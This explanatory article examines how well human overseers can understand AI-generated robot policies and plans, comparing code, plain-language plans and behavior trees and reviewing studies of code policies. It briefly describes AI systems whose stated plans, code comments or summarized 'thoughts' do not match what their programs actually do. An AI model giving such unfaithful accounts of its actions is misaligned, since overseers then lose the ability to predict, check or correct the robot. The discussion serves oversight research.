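# How Interpretable AI-Generated Robot Policies and Plans Are to Human Overseers

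## What an overseer needs to learn from a robot's policy or plan

AI models that control robots often produce something a person can read. A language model may write a short program for the robot, list the planned steps in ordinary English, or fill in a diagram of conditions and actions. Interpretability here means how much an overseer can learn from such a description about what the robot will do. An overseer is anyone who must approve, check, correct or stop the robot's behavior, whether a robotics engineer or a care worker who has never read code.

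For decades, engineers wrote robot programs themselves. They broke a task into subtasks, connected the software for perception and movement, and added logic to handle failures. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, a framework for testing models that program robots, acknowledge that this approach can be highly interpretable, but it takes a great deal of skilled labor and the programs often fail to carry over to new settings. When a model writes the program, the overseer may be the first person to read it. Liang and Zeng (2022), in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, warned early on that generated programs may cause unintended behavior in physical hardware unless someone checks them each time they run.

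### How a model comes to control a robot

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A plan is a description of intended steps, which a model usually writes before the robot acts and may revise along the way. In the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy selects actions, while a planner selects skills, proposes subgoals or weighs alternatives. A robot can have a policy without a plan, as with a gripper that closes whenever its sensors register contact.

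Roboticists first used language models as planners. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces this use to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model broke cleaning up a spill into steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and other software turned each step into movement. The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

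The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes such a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The input $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's readings $q_t$ of its own body at time $t$. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of the next several movements. It contains no sentences or code, and the network itself contains only weights, 3.3 billion of them in the fairly small VLA π0. Fu and colleagues list the lack of interpretability among the limitations of VLAs.

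Many newer systems put a planner on top of the VLA. The survey expresses this by splitting the policy in two, with an intermediate result $z_t$ between the halves. As two steps, with $\sim$ for "is drawn from", that gives:

$$z_t \sim \pi_{\text{upper}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t, I_{0:t}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{lower}}(\,\cdot \mid z_t, I_t, q_t)$$

The upper half takes the instruction and the images so far and produces $z_t$, for example the subtask "pick up the cup". The lower half turns $z_t$, the current image and body readings into motion. Google DeepMind builds its robots this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that works out the steps, coordinates with a VLA that produces the motor commands, and tracks progress until the task is done. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), the reasoning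 model can also call developer-defined functions. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reported that by November 2026 a later version of the pair was sorting car parts into trays on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

An intermediate plan isn't necessarily readable. In the system that *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studies, the planner produces waypoints that most overseers would see only as numbers. Each waypoint consists of a target configuration for the robot, a gripper state and a duration.

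General-purpose language models can also take over more of the work. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tried four arrangements, and each gives an overseer something different to look at:

- The model chooses motor forces or small movements directly, step by step. The overseer gets a stream of numbers, plus whatever text the model writes along the way.
- The model writes a controller in Python, which then runs without it. The overseer can read the program.
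- The model steers a ready-made policy with high-level commands, often in plain language. The overseer can read the commands but not the policy that carries them out.
- The model trains a new policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a score. The overseer can read the scoring rule, which shows what training rewarded and leaves open what the policy learned to do.

Real systems mix these. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models each wrote and ran code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. An overseer who read all of that code would still know nothing about how the controller balanced the robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects such arrangements to spread quickly, since any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for a language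 model in the cloud. If so, many overseers will be people who never chose to install a robot-control system.

### One instruction in three forms

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot: "Put the cup in the sink unless it is full." A language model might answer with this program:

```
cup = detect("cup")
if is_full(cup, threshold=0.2):
    say("The cup is full")
else:
    pick(cup)
    place(cup, "sink")
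```

This is a code policy, a program that the robot executes as its policy. The five functions it calls are primitives, which are ready-made functions the model can use for tasks such as detecting or grasping an object. Primitives vary widely in how much they do. Fu and colleagues contrast a single call that stacks a whole list of objects in order with low-level calls that find an object in an image from a phrase, or compute the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point. The choice of primitives affects the reader as well as the model. Primitives that do more make the program shorter but hide most of the behavior, while low-level ones show more of the behavior in code that is much harder to read.

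The same intention in free text takes two sentences:

> I will find the cup and check whether it is full. If it is full, I will leave it there and say so. Otherwise, I will put it in the sink.

A text trace is a plan or set of reasons that a model writes in ordinary language before or while it acts. It may be the message the planner sends to the lower level of the system, or commentary for whoever is watching.

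A structured plan uses a fixed notation with a defined meaning. State machines, planning languages and formulas of temporal logic all belong here, and so do behavior trees, which arrange conditions and actions under nodes that control their order. The cup instruction could become this tree:

```
Sequence
    Action: detect cup
    Fallback
        Sequence
            Condition: cup is full
            Action: say "The cup is full"
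        Sequence
            Action: pick up cup
            Action: place cup in sink
```

A Sequence runs its children in order until one fails, and a Fallback tries its children in order until one succeeds.

The three are not quite translations of one another. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave code policies their name, illustrates the difference with the task of moving a can of Coke a bit to the right. A plan in words has three steps: pick up the can, move a bit right, place the can. In the program, "pick up" becomes a loop that repeats a movement toward the can until the gripper holds it, and "a bit" becomes a shift of exactly 0.1 along one axis. Similarly, the 0.2 in the cup example appears in the program but not in the English. The tree doesn't show it either, because it is part of the condition "cup is full", though a designer could have printed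 it there.

### Four tasks that come apart

An overseer may read a policy or plan to predict the robot's next action, to judge whether everything the robot could do is acceptable, to find and repair a fault, or to decide how far to trust the robot. A form of policy or plan that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly, although people tend to call them all "understanding".

Suppose an overseer wants to predict what the robot will do with a cup half full of cold coffee on the counter. If `is_full` returns true once liquid takes up more than the given fraction of the cup, the robot will leave the cup alone and announce that it is full. Someone who has read only the two English sentences will probably expect the robot to put the cup in the sink, since half full is not full. The program supports the right prediction, but only for a reader who knows what the 0.2 measures. The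 number could just as well be the gap below the rim, in which case the robot would put the cup in the sink. For an empty cup, the English lets a reader predict the robot's behavior as well as the code does. It is also quicker to read, and the care worker can use it.

The program does better when the overseer has to judge all possible behavior, across every cup and every kitchen. It calls only `detect`, `is_full`, `say`, `pick` and `place`, so the reader can rule out that it tells the robot to pour the coffee away first, and can see that `pick` never runs on a cup that `is_full` has reported as full. The English sentences describe much the same behavior, but they don't rule out other actions, and they leave out what happens if there is no cup. The tree has a flaw that makes the robot pick up a full cup if the loudspeaker is broken. The "say" action fails, which makes the branch above it fail,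 so the Fallback moves on to its next child and the robot picks up the cup. The Python program has no such path; a failed `say` would at worst stop it with an error. A reader who has learned the notation can find the flaw in the tree's nine lines, but someone who reads the tree as an outline of the English will miss it and approve the tree.

Suppose the household complains that the robot keeps leaving behind cups with a mouthful of coffee in them. The overseer can fix this in the program with one edit, changing 0.2 to 0.8. With free text, the overseer can only reply that a little coffee is fine, and must then check the new behavior the model produces. The tree makes a different repair easy, such as adding a step that empties the cup, but its drawing doesn't show that a number is at fault. If the real cause is a dark glaze that looks like coffee to the camera, no edit to any of the three will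 fix the problem, though the code at least narrows the search to `is_full`.

The overseer's last decision is whether to leave the room while the robot works. This requires knowing how often the robot misjudges a cup, and which cups it misjudges, but none of the three forms contains that information. The program's text is the same whether `is_full` is right 99 times in 100 or 60. Liang and colleagues call their policies interpretable because they are code, but also concede that one cannot tell in advance whether a generated program will be correct. These statements are compatible because understanding a program and predicting whether it will work are different tasks.

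### Simulatability, faithfulness, verification and calibrated trust

Simulatability is how well a person can work out from a representation what the robot will do. The term comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). In its strict version, a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguishes two measures of this, the work needed to compute a single output by hand and the size of the whole model. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can hold 1,023 questions, yet any one case passes through only ten. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to policies, as how hard it is to reproduce the computation of one action from a given state and how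 hard it is to read the policy from end to end. An overseer needs to reproduce that computation to predict the next action, while reading the whole policy comes close to what it takes to judge all possible behavior.

Neither sense has a fixed scale. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective and notes that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) recasts the idea as a measurement of whether a person can reproduce the output within a reasonable margin of error and time, but adds that no specific protocol exists for making it. The cup program passes easily in both senses if the reader takes the outputs of `detect` and `is_full` as given. If `detect` is itself a neural network, as such functions often are, nobody can work out its output by hand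 from the pixels. Claims that a code policy is simulatable therefore hold only down to the level of its primitives.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated plan or reason reflects the process that produces the action. In the split policy above, the lower half receives the plan $z_t$ along with the image and the body readings, but the formula doesn't require it to give the plan much weight. A robot could announce that it will leave the full cup and then pick it up, because its training data contained many cups going into sinks. A spoken reason can also be disconnected from the process behind the action. Liang and colleagues show a robot explaining a stop with the words "I stopped moving because I saw a banana", a string that the language model wrote for the primitive `say`. The explanation may well be true, but executing the line does not make it true. Lipton distinguishes such after-the-fact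 explanations from transparency, since they can be informative without showing how a model works. Researchers test faithfulness by, for instance, altering the text and watching whether the motion changes.

Verification means checking that behavior meets a stated requirement, by proof, simulation or test. Inspecting the two branches of the cup program is enough to prove that the robot never calls `pick` on a cup that `is_full` has reported as full. This does not prove that the robot never lifts a full cup, because `is_full` could be wrong. Checking that requires filling cups to various levels, real or simulated, and running the robot on them. Verification is useful when a policy is too large to read, because nobody has to understand the policy, but someone still has to state the right requirement.

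Trust is calibrated when it is high for plans that are right and low for plans that are wrong. An accurate overall impression of the robot is not enough. Suppose nine plans in ten are right, and an overseer who knows this approves nine in ten at random. That overseer will also approve nine in ten of the bad plans. Lipton makes a related point about handing control to a model: it matters which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. If it errs only where people err too, handing over control makes results no worse on average, but if it fails on cases people find easy, there is a reason to keep someone watching. In the kitchen, an overseer with calibrated trust lets the robot handle the clear glasses and looks up when it reaches for the dark mug.

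## Policies written as code: how they are made and what a reader can inspect

Two ways of producing code policies developed separately. In one, a language model translates an instruction into a program, which the robot runs immediately. In the other, a computer tests many programs in a simulator and keeps those that score well, so the resulting program may work in a way nobody planned. Newer systems combine the two. The method affects how much of the program exists for an overseer to read before the robot moves, and whether the numbers in it represent anything a person had in mind.

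### From an instruction to a running program

Code as Policies, by Liang and colleagues, used Codex, an OpenAI model that is long out of date, but the steps are still a good introduction. The prompt starts with hints, mostly import statements listing the functions the model may call. Examples follow, each with an instruction written as a Python comment and the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the text. For an instruction to stack the blocks in the empty bowl, Codex wrote four lines. The first two call `parse_obj`, which turns the descriptions "empty bowl" and "blocks" into names of objects on the table. The third joins the names into one list with the bowl at the front, and the fourth passes that list to `stack_objs_in_order`.

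But `parse_obj` is itself a language model with its own prompt, and it writes more code each time the program calls it. Someone who approves the four lines before the robot moves therefore does so before some of the program has been written. In another example, the description is "the left most block", and the snippet that `parse_obj` writes lists the blocks by name, looks up their positions and picks the one with the smallest horizontal coordinate.

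The function in the last line, `stack_objs_in_order`, doesn't exist yet. The system parses the code to find undefined functions, then prompts the model to write each one from little more than its name and arguments. For this one, the model wrote a short loop that calls `put_first_on_second` to place each object in the list on the one before it. If a new function calls others that don't exist, the process repeats until every function is defined. Here it stops after one round because `put_first_on_second` is a primitive. On 37 robotics programming problems, the larger Codex model passed the tests 95% of the time when it filled in functions this way, against 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. Liang and colleagues also say the divided code is easier to read, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

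Before execution, the system rejects any text that contains import statements, names starting with two underscores, or calls to Python's `exec` and `eval`. It then runs the text with `exec`, supplying a list of the functions the program may use. The checks are meant to keep the program from using anything outside that list. They don't test what the arm will do, so a program that drives the gripper into the table would pass.

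The measurements concern task success. In a simulated tabletop world of colored blocks and bowls, the system completed 80% of multi-step tasks with instructions and objects that were not in the prompt, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language. On tasks that needed geometry, such as arranging blocks along a diagonal, the programs succeeded 62% of the time, while the language planner could not attempt them.

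### Searching for a program that scores well

The search route needs no instruction, only a reward $R$ for each action taken in each state. The aim is to find the program $\pi^*$ with the highest expected total reward over an episode of length $T$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Reinforcement learning of a neural policy has the same objective, but here $\Pi$, the set of candidate policies, contains only programs. This makes the search hard because changing one symbol can make a program that drives well hit the wall, so the search has no gradient to follow.

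Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by using a neural network as a guide. Their framework, PIRL, first trains a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searches for a program that imitates it. The search generates variants of the current program and tunes their numbers until their outputs match the network's. A half-finished program gets the car into positions that the network never would, so PIRL lets the program drive a lap, records what the network would have done at each moment, and adds these records to the examples used for imitation. Without that step, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

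People also had to supply a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search can consider. Here the sketch limited it to programs made of standard feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. The search also failed without a sketch, so people partly designed the readable form of the result.

The resulting program for acceleration uses two of the 29 available sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly on the center line of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. A feedback formula then turns the gap between the actual and target engine speeds into acceleration. Since the formula has the same three coefficients in both cases, a reader can see that the car's position on the track changes only the target engine speed.

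The program was clearer than the network but slower. On the easier of two tracks it took about 62 seconds per lap, compared with 54 for the network, and on the harder one it took 2:39, compared with 1:50. However, the program finished on all four new tracks, while the network crashed on each of them.

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced LEAPS, which needs neither a sketch nor a network to imitate. They generated 50,000 random programs and used most of them to train a model that maps programs to a continuous space, where programs that behave alike are close together. To solve a task, LEAPS samples points in this space, decodes each one into a program, runs it, and shifts its sampling toward the points whose programs earned the most reward. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around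 a grid and picks up or puts down markers.

LEAPS programs and an ordinary neural policy both earned full reward on two of the six tasks. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the programs still earned full reward, but the neural policy earned none, even though it had been retrained on the larger grid. On Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square, the neural policy earned 0.90 and the LEAPS program earned 0.45.

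### Language models that propose the next candidate

Random changes to a program's text mostly produce nonsense, whereas a language model can read a program that crashes and suggest a sensible change. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to suggest changes during the search. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft must settle on a landing pad. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers and either fires one of three engines or does nothing.

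OpenAI's GPT-4o writes an initial set of policies, and a simulator scores each by its average reward over ten episodes. The model then writes new versions of the better ones. The information given to the model makes a large difference. With about 45 calls to the model, two methods that gave it little more than which policies scored better reached average rewards of 9.1 and 6.2. A third method that also supplied episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task reached 66.6.

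Extending that third method to about 200 calls produced a 59-line policy with an average reward of 143.6. A neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, averaged 214 after roughly the same number of simulated steps. However, the program landed successfully in 70% of episodes and the network in 60%, where success means a reward of at least 200. The program thus tends to land well or fail badly. Its higher success rate is weak evidence, though, because the difference is a single landing if the rates come from ten episodes, as the scores during the search did.

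Guo and colleagues print an excerpt of the winning policy, which begins as follows (comments removed):

```
def policy(state):
    x, y, vx, vy, angle, w, left_leg, right_leg = state
    if y > 0.6:
        if vy < -1.0: return 2
        if angle > 0.05 or w > 0.1: return 3
        if angle < -0.05 or w < -0.1: return 1
```

The second line names the eight inputs: position, velocity, tilt, speed of rotation (`w`), and whether each leg touches the ground. The third restricts the rules that follow to high altitude. The fourth fires the main engine (action 2) if the lander is falling faster than 1.0. The fifth fires the right-hand engine if the lander leans or rotates too far in the positive direction, and the sixth fires the left-hand engine if it leans or rotates too far in the negative direction.

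A `return` ends the function, so if the lander is falling too fast, the code fires the main engine before correcting the tilt, however far the lander leans. The last two lines look symmetrical, but they limit how fast the lander rights itself from one side and not from the other. If it leans in the negative direction and is already swinging upright at a rate of 0.2, the fifth line runs because `w` is above 0.1, and this slows the recovery. If it leans the other way, the test on `angle` already holds, so the same line keeps pushing it upright however fast it is turning. Probably nobody intended this asymmetry, and it would be very hard to find in the roughly 10,000 parameters of the neural network.

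However, the excerpt is simplified. The full policy that flew has additional rules for rotation and leg contact, so it may not show the lopsided behavior. An overseer would have to read all 59 lines to find out.

In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also showed the model pictures of what each program did. Their system, MLES, performed about as well as PPO on Lunar Lander. It also produced programs that drove a simulated car from camera images. These covered 96% of the test tracks on average, compared with 95% for PPO. The 2,000 calls to the model for the driving task cost about 42 cents.

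The pictures were useful because they can show faults that scores miss. A search that used scores alone produced a driving program that covered 100% of one track, but a plot of its path shows the car leaving the road at the last turn and getting back with a large correction. The score doesn't reflect this error, and a reader might not find it in the code either without working through that turn by hand.

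### The case for code

The main argument for writing policies as code is that the text a person reads is the text that runs. Python executes the program line by line, so no separate process can choose the actions while the text describes something else. The text is therefore a faithful description of the policy at the level of the code, which readers cannot assume of a plan in ordinary language.

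Code also makes conditions and limits explicit. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the user tells a robot to move right until it sees an apple, and the model writes a loop that sets a sideways velocity of 0.1 while the detector finds no apple. The loop has no time limit, so a reader can tell that the robot will keep going if no apple appears. When the user asks for the same thing "but faster", the velocity becomes 0.2, and a reader who finds this too fast knows which number to change. Automatic provers can also analyze such code.

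None of this requires the whole system to be readable. Hu and colleagues argue that even if a neural network handles perception, people can still inspect the decisions when a program makes them from the network's output. This seems right, but inspecting the program is less useful when more of the behavior is determined by the primitives and the learned numbers.

The guarantee covers only the text that Python executes, which excludes the comments that readers also rely on. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the generated programs. The students reported that they could understand the code and found the detailed comments particularly helpful. But in the best driving program, at least one comment is wrong. A line that adds 0.05 to the throttle has the comment "Gradual increase on straights". The function resets the throttle to zero at every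 step, so once the car is moving, the throttle on a straight is always 0.05. The program also computes where the curbs are, with a comment describing this step, but never uses the result. A student relying on these comments would have expected the throttle to build up on straights and the curbs to affect the driving.

Even faithful code doesn't explain why the model wrote it. MLES stores a short "thought" with each program, in which the model summarizes its idea. In the thought for the best lander, the model mentions lower action thresholds for quicker decisions, but the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.15, higher than the 0.05 in the hand-written program that started the search. Larger multipliers elsewhere partly offset this increase. The thresholds may be lower than in the program's immediate parent, but a reader with only the thought and the final program can't tell.

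### What people have done with these programs

Most claims that these policies are interpretable rest on the fact that they are programs. Liang and colleagues claim interpretability in one sentence and then report success rates. Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and they count a policy as interpretable if it fits their programming language and sketch. Guo and colleagues point out that their policy is 59 lines long, but they had nobody read it. The 20 students in the MLES study read programs but only reported how well they understood them, and people often misjudge their own understanding. None of these four papers tested whether a reader could predict what a program would do.

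Trivedi and colleagues went further and had people repair programs. The participants were three people who could program but knew neither the Karel tasks nor the language that LEAPS uses. Each worked on three programs that had fallen short of full reward, with 30 minutes per program, including the time to learn the language. They could change up to five statements, and then tried again from the original with at most three changes. These were the average rewards:

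| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues summarize this as average improvements of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. FourCorner raises both averages substantially because its starting reward was so low that its gains were 200% and 268%. In absolute terms, reward rose by an average of 0.32 and 0.41, which is still a lot for half an hour's work.

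FourCorner also shows why people can easily repair some programs by reading and editing them, which they could not do with the weights of a neural network. The task is to place a marker in each corner of the grid. The program that LEAPS found takes one step, turns right more than twenty times in a row, and places one marker. Anyone who can read it can see that the turning is useless and that the robot never reaches the other corners. One participant repaired the program with three edits. The robot then walked nine squares, placed a marker and turned, four times over, which earned full reward.

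The experiment doesn't show how much the participants understood. The interface replayed the robot's behavior and displayed the new reward after each change, so they could have made progress by trial and error. There was no comparison group without the replay. Practice also improved the results of the three-edit round, since it came after the five-edit round.

An overseer who can't program needs a way to change the code without editing it. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, built a system called ARCHITECT in which a supervisor watches a real robot arm and says what went wrong. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 receives the correction and a record of what the program did. The agent turns the correction into a "skill", a note containing written advice and a code pattern, and rewrites the program. The skills stay in a library that the agent consults before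 it writes anything new.

After up to five rounds of expert correction per task, ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts (ten on each of eight tasks), against 14 for Code as Policies and 29 for π0.5, the better of two VLAs in the main comparison. Those systems received no corrections, so the comparison reflects the value of human help as much as that of code. When a vision-language model gave the corrections instead of a person, ARCHITECT succeeded in only 30 attempts.

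Chen and colleagues also ran a study in which six participants corrected the robot, first as it stood a cup on a table and then as it stood a pasta box on a shelf. The robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library and 0.83 with the skills from the participant's own earlier session. The study measured effort and task success. Participants watched the robot and talked to it, but the procedure did not require them to look at the program.

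It might have been worth looking. One supervisor told the robot to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go if the box was high enough to fall. The agent wrote a skill with these two lines at its center:

```
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
set_gripper_width(0.085)
```

The arm moves down by at most 25 centimeters, stopping early if the measured force reaches 5 newtons, and then the gripper opens. The supervisor mentioned neither number but can read and change both in the code. The same skill includes written advice never to let go before contact, but the code doesn't check whether contact occurred. If the shelf is more than 25 centimeters below, the arm will stop in mid-air and the next line will drop the box, unless the first function raises an error. The supervisor had ruled out letting go in mid-air, and would learn of the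 problem either by reading the code or after the box fell.

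## What code leaves out as an explanation

The supervisor of the pasta-box task could have found the danger by reading two lines of code, because the fault was in those lines. But much of what determines a robot's behavior is elsewhere, and may be inside a primitive, in a number set during training, in the shape of the gripper, or in a choice the model makes after the overseer has finished reading. Even overseers who program well face this problem, and people who don't program also have trouble understanding explanations of programs.

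### Primitives hide perception and control

When the cup isn't full, the cup program makes four calls: `detect`, `is_full`, `pick` and `place`. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each call works 95% of the time and that failures are independent. The probability that the whole job succeeds is then

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

The program's logic has no errors, but the robot still fails nearly one time in five. That figure assumes the four calls fail independently, which doesn't distort it much. The success rate could range from 80%, if no two failures ever coincided, to 95%, if all the failures fell on the same awkward cups. With ten calls instead of four, the success rate would drop to 60% if failures were independent.

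The calls also fail in different ways. If `pick` misses, the cup stays on the counter, where anyone watching can see it. If `is_full` returns the wrong answer, the program takes the wrong branch without an error message, since every line ran as written. The robot then announces that an empty cup is full, or lifts a full one.

Real primitives cause failures of this kind even when experts write the programs. For CaP-X, Fu and colleagues report that seven of them, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote reference programs for seven simulated tasks and debugged them until the average success rate reached 88.5%. The expert program for stacking one cube on another worked in 73% of simulated trials. The team also used reinforcement learning to improve a small language model's robot programs. During this training, they gave the programs exact object positions from the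 simulator, because errors in perception and control would have penalized correct code.

A primitive can also change while the program that calls it stays the same. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes URAI, a system in which a coding agent writes the primitives, which it calls tools. One author guided the agent through seven revisions of a pick-and-place tool so that it could fold a shirt. The original version treated the shirt as a large rigid object and so rejected every point on it. Later versions pinch the cloth, coordinate two arms and tilt the wrists outward while carrying. The tool's name and arguments stayed the same, so a program that calls it would look the same before and after the revisions.

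The best reply is to review each tool once, document it, and freeze it. Ge and colleagues froze URAI's thirteen reusable tools before testing. Someone who has studied those tools can read any number of short programs that call them. This is probably the right arrangement for most robots, but the documentation needs success rates as well as descriptions, and a tool's success rate also depends on the inputs it is given. The final folding tool succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts when a person chose where it should pinch the shirt, but in only 5 of 40 when AI models chose. In most of the failed attempts by two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the first pinch was at the tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing.

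### Numbers that come from training

In some code policies, a language model writes the formulas and a training process fills in the numbers. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, used this method to let people without a technical background teach a simulated racing car. The person gives instructions in English and demonstrates by driving the car. From the instructions, the model lists the relevant quantities, describes in an English paragraph how they should combine, plans each connection, and writes a small trainable program. The demonstrations then determine the program's weights $\Theta$:

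$$\hat{\Theta} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \lVert a - \pi_{\Theta}(s) \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrated situations $s$ and the actions $a$ the person took in them. Training adjusts the weights to bring the program's actions as close as possible to the person's.

One of the generated programs computes the steering command as a sum of three terms. The first multiplies a weight, `w_x`, by the average sideways position of the road ahead. The code sets `w_x` to 0.30, which is the language model's initial guess. Training changes this value, but a reader of the code could easily assume that the car drives with it. Nothing in the excerpt that Zhu and colleagues print would stop the weight from changing sign, which would make the car steer the other way on the same road.

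The size of a weight matters too. Zhu and colleagues give a minimal example of a controller meant to hold a speed of 60. When the car is going 40, the gap is 20 and the controller sets the throttle to 0.2, so the weights multiply the gap by 0.01. If training had produced 0.05 instead, the same program would set the throttle to 1.0.

The English paragraph shown to the user summarizes the car's strategy. Because the model writes it before training, it includes the structure and some constants but not the fitted weights. It is still useful. One summary gave a desired speed of 25 near a sharp corner and 85 when no corner was near, and it used the variable name `border` for the corner's sharpness. The participant adopted the term and asked for maximum speed wherever `border` was below 0.4, and the model wrote that condition into the next program. But the summary can't show users what their own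 driving has taught the car. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy learns the slow speed as "fast".

Zhu and colleagues tested the system with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave demonstrations to an ordinary neural network. On the training track, both groups' cars averaged a speed of about 50, but the InterPReT group needed 44% less demonstration data. On new tracks, the InterPReT group's cars were faster by about 8 on the same scale.

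This experiment measured driving performance and usability, not comprehension. Nobody asked the participants to predict from the summary what the car would do at a particular bend. They did rate how well they expected the car to drive on other tracks, and the InterPReT group was not significantly more optimistic, although its cars were better. The results show no sign that reading the strategy helped people judge how well it would work on other tracks, though with 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

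The obvious remedy is to rewrite the summary after training to include the fitted numbers. These programs have few weights compared with an ordinary network, and each applies to a named quantity, so the list would be short enough to read. The new summary would at least correct the impression that `w_x` is 0.30. Working out what several weighted terms do together is harder. Watching the car start from different positions, which InterPReT also allows, probably helps more with that.

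### Short programs and complete ones

If primitives hide too much, developers can replace them with lower-level calls to show more of the behavior in the program. CaP-X measured how this affects success across 12 models and seven tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. In the easiest condition, the models had high-level primitives and exact object positions. Fu and colleagues then replaced the exact positions with real perception software, broke the primitives into their low-level parts, and finally removed the examples of how to use those parts. Average success fell at each step. Crashes accounted for only some of the decline, and other programs ran to the end but still failed.

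For a reader, this means that the complete program is both harder to follow and more likely to be wrong. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, print some low-level code that a model wrote while controlling a robot arm. It includes this calculation:

```
ab = np.linalg.lstsq(np.stack([d1, -d2], 1), t2 - t1, rcond=None)[0]
```

This code takes the lines of sight from two cameras to the same object, finds where they pass closest to each other, and uses the midpoint of that gap as the object's position. A reader can understand every step and still not know which object this is or what the robot will do with it, whereas the purpose of `pick(cup)` is easy to guess.

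Until recently, developers had a good reason to keep programs short, because the high-level primitives that shorten them also made the robot more successful. That is no longer true of the strongest models. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in AMP1, an Apple system in which a model writes new code at each turn while the robot works. It compared a basic version with one that added primitives for grasping and placing. The six weakest models did up to 17.6 percentage points better with the primitives, but the four strongest did up to 7.5 points worse, even though they were free not to use them.

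Bagherieh and colleagues attribute this to the information that the routines hide. If a grasp fails, the picking routine tries again and reports only whether it eventually succeeded. A strong model would have learned something from the failed attempt, and so would an overseer reading the log, who can't tell a clean grasp from one that took several tries. The models alone may not explain why the result differs from CaP-X's, because AMP1 lets them correct mistakes between turns. Fu and colleagues had already found that one model using low-level calls could match its performance with high-level calls when it had several turns and feedback. Either way, developers who use the best models now have a reason to drop the primitives that kept programs readable.

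Dividing a long program into functions that people check once can still help. Fu and colleagues collected the functions that models had written in successful runs and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the ones that recurred, which produced a library of nine general-purpose functions. A reader can usually treat such a function as a primitive and read its code when something looks odd, which isn't possible with a neural network that detects cups. This approach depends on the library staying small and the function names being accurate.

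### Reasons and rejected options

A program shows what the robot will do under which conditions, but the reasons often appear only in the text the model writes before the code, if at all. In one simulated AMP1 episode, the robot had to put a banana in a bowl. The model aimed the gripper at the measured point nearest the banana's center instead of the center itself. It explained in its reasoning that a banana is curved, so its center may lie outside the fruit. An engineer who saw only the code might simplify it to use the center, and the gripper could then close beside the banana.

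Bagherieh and colleagues searched the code and the reasoning from 1,200 episodes for recurring skills. Some skills appeared only in the reasoning: planning to grasp an object by its handle or stem (34% of episodes), working out the order for stacking or moving several objects (12%), giving up on a failed strategy (12%), and deciding which objects belonged to a category named in the instruction (7%). These figures are rough because they come from matching patterns in text.

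Decisions about categories matter most to someone who has to approve the robot's behavior. One task was to clear away the organic objects, which included a pomegranate. If the program lists the objects to move, an overseer can see that the pomegranate is among them. But if a wooden bowl is missing from the list, the overseer can't tell whether the model excluded it or never detected it.

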